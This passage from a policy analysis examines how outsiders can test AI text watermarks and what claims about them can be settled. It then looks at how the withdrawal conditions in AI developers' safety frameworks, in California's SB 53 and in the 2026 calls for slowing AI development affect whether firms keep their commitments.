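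The researcher would need more passages to notice that a developer has weakened its mark. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the change, the researcher would need about 35 passages to notice a fall in the detection rate from 95% to 80%, and about 220 to notice a fall to 90%. Even 220 passages are only 88,000 tokens, which cost very little to generate. The researcher could repeat the test every month with the same prompts and publish the series. The detection rate can also fall for innocent reasons, such as a new model whose word choices are more predictable, so the researcher should run the test again on the old model if it is still available.

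Access is the main obstacle to checking these promises, because a developer could withdraw permission from a tester who publishes an embarrassing result. A few independent testers with guaranteed access would be more useful than many whom the developer can drop.

### Which claims outsiders can settle

Marking also comes with claims about quality, privacy and robustness, which a detection rate does not settle. Nemecek and colleagues collected the claims that users and developers made when Anthropic announced its mark in August 2026, and sorted them by what would settle each one. Anyone can test some of the claims with public tools. Testing others requires something that only the developer can provide, and a few require institutions that don't yet exist.

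| Claim | What would settle it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The mark adds no hidden characters and no extra tokens | Inspect the text character by character and count the tokens | Public tools |
| The mark does not make the output worse | Compare answers with the mark on and off | Public tools for the general method, the developer's help for Claude or Gemini |
| The mark survives light editing but not a full rewrite | Edit marked text and run the detector on it | The same |
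| Text that a person wrote and Claude polished may test as marked | Measure how often this happens | A detector that reports its score |
| The mark does not identify the user | Audit how the company assigns its keys | New institutions |
| Even a low error rate wrongly flags many people | Publish the detector's settings and its errors across a large population | The developer's help and new institutions |

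The researchers distinguish between a method and a product that uses it. Their tests of SynthID-Text, for example, are evidence about the method but not about Anthropic's version of it. Much of the August argument confused the two. Critics cited damage to code from an older kind of watermark, and defenders cited Google's results as if they settled the matter for Claude.

The claim about hidden characters is the only one that outsiders could test directly on Claude. They tested it, and Anthropic's account held up. This is mild evidence for its other assurances, though a company has more reason to be accurate about claims anyone can check.

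Approved organisations can now test edited text with Anthropic's or OpenAI's detector, which they couldn't do when Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September. They still can't compare Claude's answers with and without the mark.

The claim that a watermark does not identify users is the hardest to check. The published version of SynthID-Text carries no information about the user. But a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text to a customer by finding the key that matches. The output would look the same to everyone else.

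Checking a text against every customer's key would be feasible for long documents. Suppose a company has 300,000 business customers, each with its own key, and marking raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.6, as in the earlier example. A 1% false-positive rate for each key would produce 3,000 false matches per text, so the company needs a much stricter threshold. Limiting the chance of any false match to 1% would raise the threshold to about 5.4 standard deviations. About 8% of marked 400-token passages would pass that threshold, compared with about 82% of marked 1,000-token passages.

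Nobody has produced evidence that any developer uses its mark to trace text to users. Anthropic says its mark cannot identify a person, an organisation or a conversation, but it cannot prove this by releasing samples of text. A company that stores users' conversations could also trace a passage by searching them, without any watermark.

Nemecek and colleagues call for developers to release paired samples and settings, which each developer could do alone. They also call for independent audits of keys and detectors, an agreed way to run the tests, and a common interface through which outsiders can query every developer's detector. The Code of Practice's February 2027 deadline for joining up detectors is relevant to that interface. If the Code proves inadequate, the AI Act lets the Commission impose common rules on marking and detection.

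The European Commission's AI Office may already be able to act as an auditor, because it could use its right of access to see how Anthropic, Google or OpenAI assigns its keys. But the Office is only required to publish its decisions, so if it examined a company's keys informally and found nothing wrong, users might never hear about it.

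## Reading the conditions under which a developer may withdraw

A developer that promised to mark its outputs only while its rivals do can stop if they stop, without breaking its promise. This condition can also give rivals a reason to keep marking.

### How a threat to stop can hold rivals to a promise

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer earned 102 a year if both marked, 100 if neither did, and 110 if it did not mark while its rival did. If they choose only once, neither marks. But developers compete year after year, so each can promise to mark for as long as the other does and to stop for good if the other stops. A developer that stops first then earns 110 that year and 100 in every later year, instead of 102 every year.

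Whether cheating pays depends on δ, the weight a developer puts on next year's profit compared with this year's. Keeping the promise is at least as good if

102/(1 − δ) ≥ 110 + 100δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ (110 − 102)/(110 − 100) = 0.8. If the rival takes two years to notice, the cheat earns 110 twice, and δ² must be at least 0.8. In general, if cheating stays hidden for T years, δ to the power T must be at least 0.8.

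| Time before the rival notices and responds | Weight on next year's profit needed to keep the promise |
|---|---|
| One month | 0.07 |
| Six months | 0.64 |
| One year | 0.80 |
| Two years | 0.89 |
| Five years | 0.96 |

Suppose a developer discounts future profits by 10% a year and sees a 10% yearly chance that new technology or a new law will end the arrangement. The weight it gives next year's profits is then 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. It keeps its promise if rivals would notice a breach within a year, but breaks it if they would take two years. Monthly tests of a detector would therefore help rivals trust each other, as well as inform the public.

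The threat is weak because joint marking is worth only 2 a year to each developer. If the rival would stop marking only temporarily, a developer with a weight of 0.9 would keep its promise only if the stoppage lasted at least six years. The required weight also rises, from 0.80 to 0.84, if the rival has a 5% chance each year of wrongly concluding that the developer has cheated and would respond by stopping for good.

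Where a law requires marking, rivals can't threaten to drop their own marks in response to a competitor. If OpenAI weakened its mark in the EU, Anthropic could not lawfully switch off its own, so the regulator would have to penalize OpenAI.

Developers have written their most detailed withdrawal conditions into frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle models that could cause a catastrophe. These frameworks cover risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, not output marking, but they show how companies word a commitment that they may later want to withdraw from.

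### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. The strongest commitment, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, was to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

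The companies made no exception for what rivals might do. But they kept a large say in setting the thresholds, so a company could keep the promise by choosing a high threshold or changing it later.

### How Anthropic replaced its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer).

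The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records several smaller retreats before the large one. In October 2024 the company moved its full risk assessments from every three months to every six, and dropped a commitment to protect its less dangerous models against copying. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, eight days before releasing its first model under its stricter security standard, it narrowed the list of insiders that the standard had to protect against. Anthropic gave a technical reason each time, for example that few employees could steal a model and that such thefts hardly affected the risks in question. It also added safeguards, including a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

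Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite removed the promise to pause. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

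According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke a commitment when it dropped its promise to pause, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic changed its policy openly rather than secretly ignoring it. But a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic gave up its promise when that began to look likely. A forecaster should therefore treat any commitment that a company can rewrite on its own as a statement of its current intentions.

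The promise had some effect while it lasted. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the independent research centre GovAI, notes that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

### What Anthropic promises now

An appendix to Anthropic's current policy sets out when the company will still delay its own work. In it, a "highly capable" model is one that could replace the company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

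| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | It will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
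| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |
| Several developers are close together and at least one is careless | No promise to delay, although it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The second row is a conditional promise like the one in the two-developer example, but it depends on every competitor. If there are five competitors, and each has a 90% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, there is only a 59% chance that all five can. The last row, in which Anthropic is free to continue, may therefore be the usual case.

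The rewrite made it easier to see when Anthropic uses the exception. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' systems are risky anyway, the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with theirs and describe what the company did to press for regulation. If that argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, must approve the report. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review.

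Anthropic has since loosened one part of this. From July 2026 it must show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read them. The company said it made the change because some details are too sensitive to share so widely. Version 3.4, which contains the change, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

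### Marginal-risk clauses at other developers

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax a safeguard if rivals release similar systems without it. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

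These conditions are fairly demanding on paper, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis, argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because of how it handles the level of assurance OpenAI needs. The Decoder notes that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It warns that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic gave similar reasoning a year later.

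In its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta promises to stop development if it cannot reduce a critical risk. But a risk counts as critical only if the model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. If a rival has already released something equally dangerous, Meta's model may not meet that condition, and the promise would then not apply, without Meta having to invoke an exception.

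| Developer and version | What releases it from the safeguard | How outsiders would find out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI promises a public acknowledgement |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high and rivals' systems are part of the case for going ahead | The published report, with some redactions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar safeguards | They would have to compare Google's conduct with its recommendations |
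| Meta, February 2025 | The model adds no danger that others do not already pose | They would have to check Meta's risk assessment |

Clauses like OpenAI's also allow standards to fall a long way without any company breaking its commitments. Suppose four developers have safeguards rated 80 on some scale and a fifth releases a dangerous system with safeguards rated 40. Each of the four could lower its safeguards to 41 and still be more protective than the fifth.

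A marginal-risk clause would be even easier to trigger for output marking. A developer that reserved the right to stop marking when a comparable product offers unmarked text could stop today in most of the world, because ChatGPT's text is unmarked by default outside the EU and many companies sell access to unmarked open-weight models. A useful clause would specify which rivals count, what market share they must hold and what evidence is needed.

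Anthropic's reason for its exception also applies poorly to marking. If a careful developer pauses, a careless one may take the lead, which could leave everyone less safe. But a developer that is the only one to mark its output mainly loses some customers, and the public is hardly worse off than if nobody marked.

### What the EU AI Office accepts

The AI Office discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026 with companies that had signed the EU's 2025 code for general-purpose models, which is separate from the Code of Practice on marking. Uuk reports that the Office would accept use of the clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with proper evidence and procedures.

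That leaves open what counts as exceptional. OpenAI's four conditions fit the Office's description reasonably well. Anthropic's procedure also requires evidence and senior approval, but it is part of a regular report, so the company could use the same argument several times a year. If rivals' carelessness becomes normal, the Office will have to decide whether it still counts as exceptional.

Article 50 contains no such exception for marking, so a provider that leaves its chatbot's text unmarked in the EU cannot defend itself by showing that a rival does the same.

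### How California's SB 53 makes a framework binding

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

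SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, but developers still write those promises themselves. A developer can include a marginal-risk clause, or weaken its framework next year if it explains the change. Promising less makes compliance easier, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the text vague.

A developer's best-known promises may also be outside the binding document. OpenAI published a separate framework to meet the Californian and European rules and kept its Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the two overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also covers some legal requirements in separate documents. To tell whether a broken promise also breaches SB 53, a reader must first find out which document contains it.

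The law's first public test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for systems with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that it had complied, and that the safeguards were necessary only when a model could also act independently for long periods. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of an ambiguous sentence that OpenAI had written. Penalties would be better evidence of how much the law constrains developers, and a forecaster should look for them before relying on the law.

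A $1 million penalty is 0.1% of a $1 billion margin, whereas cheating in the two-developer example was worth 8%. SB 53 is therefore more likely to work by exposing changes sooner than through fines. If a developer must announce a weaker framework within 30 days, rivals and customers can respond almost at once, but the rule does little about a company that weakens its practices without changing its written framework. SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risk, so it does not make promises to mark text enforceable.

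### The 2026 calls for shared limits

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had published a report arguing that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic did not propose to pause alone. It argued, in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), that a pause by one lab would only change who leads, and that several labs in several countries would have to stop together and check on each other. It added that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". This is the problem of slow detection in the table above, but with much more to gain from cheating.

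In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. The AI Daily Brief lists objections to the letter, including that the industry wanted Washington to stop work that companies could in theory stop themselves.

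Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace on 12 September. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all backed its direction, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape rules to protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

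The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. It included independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining access they should not have, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

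On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles, including risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside each company. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the plan would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block training or release. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control. Sacks replied that large labs could absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan but makers of small custom models could not. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress,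 although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects resistance from the White House.

### Whether firms cannot act alone or prefer not to

Anthropic has taken some steps alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company committed to giving evaluators access like an employee's and has begun working with them. VandeHei and Allen report that it also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has paused the general release of new advanced models. These steps are hard to dismiss as talk, since a six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead over rivals.

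They also count against the strongest version of the claim that no company can act alone. A company that says so usually means that acting alone would harm it more than it is willing to accept. That is believable for a long pause, which could make a developer lose its lead, its investors and many of its researchers, but much less believable for audits, published test results or output marking. Google marked Gemini's text for two years while its main rivals did not mark theirs, and Anthropic has probably lost less than 1% of its customers because of its worldwide mark.

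Amodei argues that acting first can even benefit a company. Recruits often choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and once a few of them tell the companies they turned down, those companies become interested in the practice too. This is the reputational gain b from the earlier inequality, in the form of staff rather than sales. The effect is probably stronger for practices that researchers admire than for a text watermark.

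The charge of regulatory capture is partly right about who would benefit. An audit that costs $5 million a year takes 0.5% of a $1 billion margin but 50% of a $10 million margin, so a rule without a size threshold would protect large companies. Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. The proposed wait between models would fall mainly on the leading labs, so a company that only wanted to keep out start-ups would not choose it. The wait might still suit those labs, since none would lose ground to the others if all had to wait.

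In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf therefore questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A company's motives matter less if someone else enforces the rule, and Amodei now also asks for outside enforcement.

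The leaders' conduct after September is more informative than their statements. If distrust were the only obstacle, companies that all favoured a slower pace could have signed a pledge that took effect once all of them had joined, with outside checks and a penalty for breaking it. Instead, they signed a voluntary accord. They have some good reasons for not going further alone. Competition law limits what rivals may agree, and Amodei concedes that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. But neither reason prevents a company from publishing the exact conditions under which it would accept a binding limit.

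The calls are therefore good evidence that leading developers will not bear a large loss alone, but weak evidence that they could not do more at a modest loss. Anthropic plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the framework contains commitments for Anthropic itself, outsiders can check whether they specify which rivals matter, what evidence would release the company, and the consequences of breaking them.
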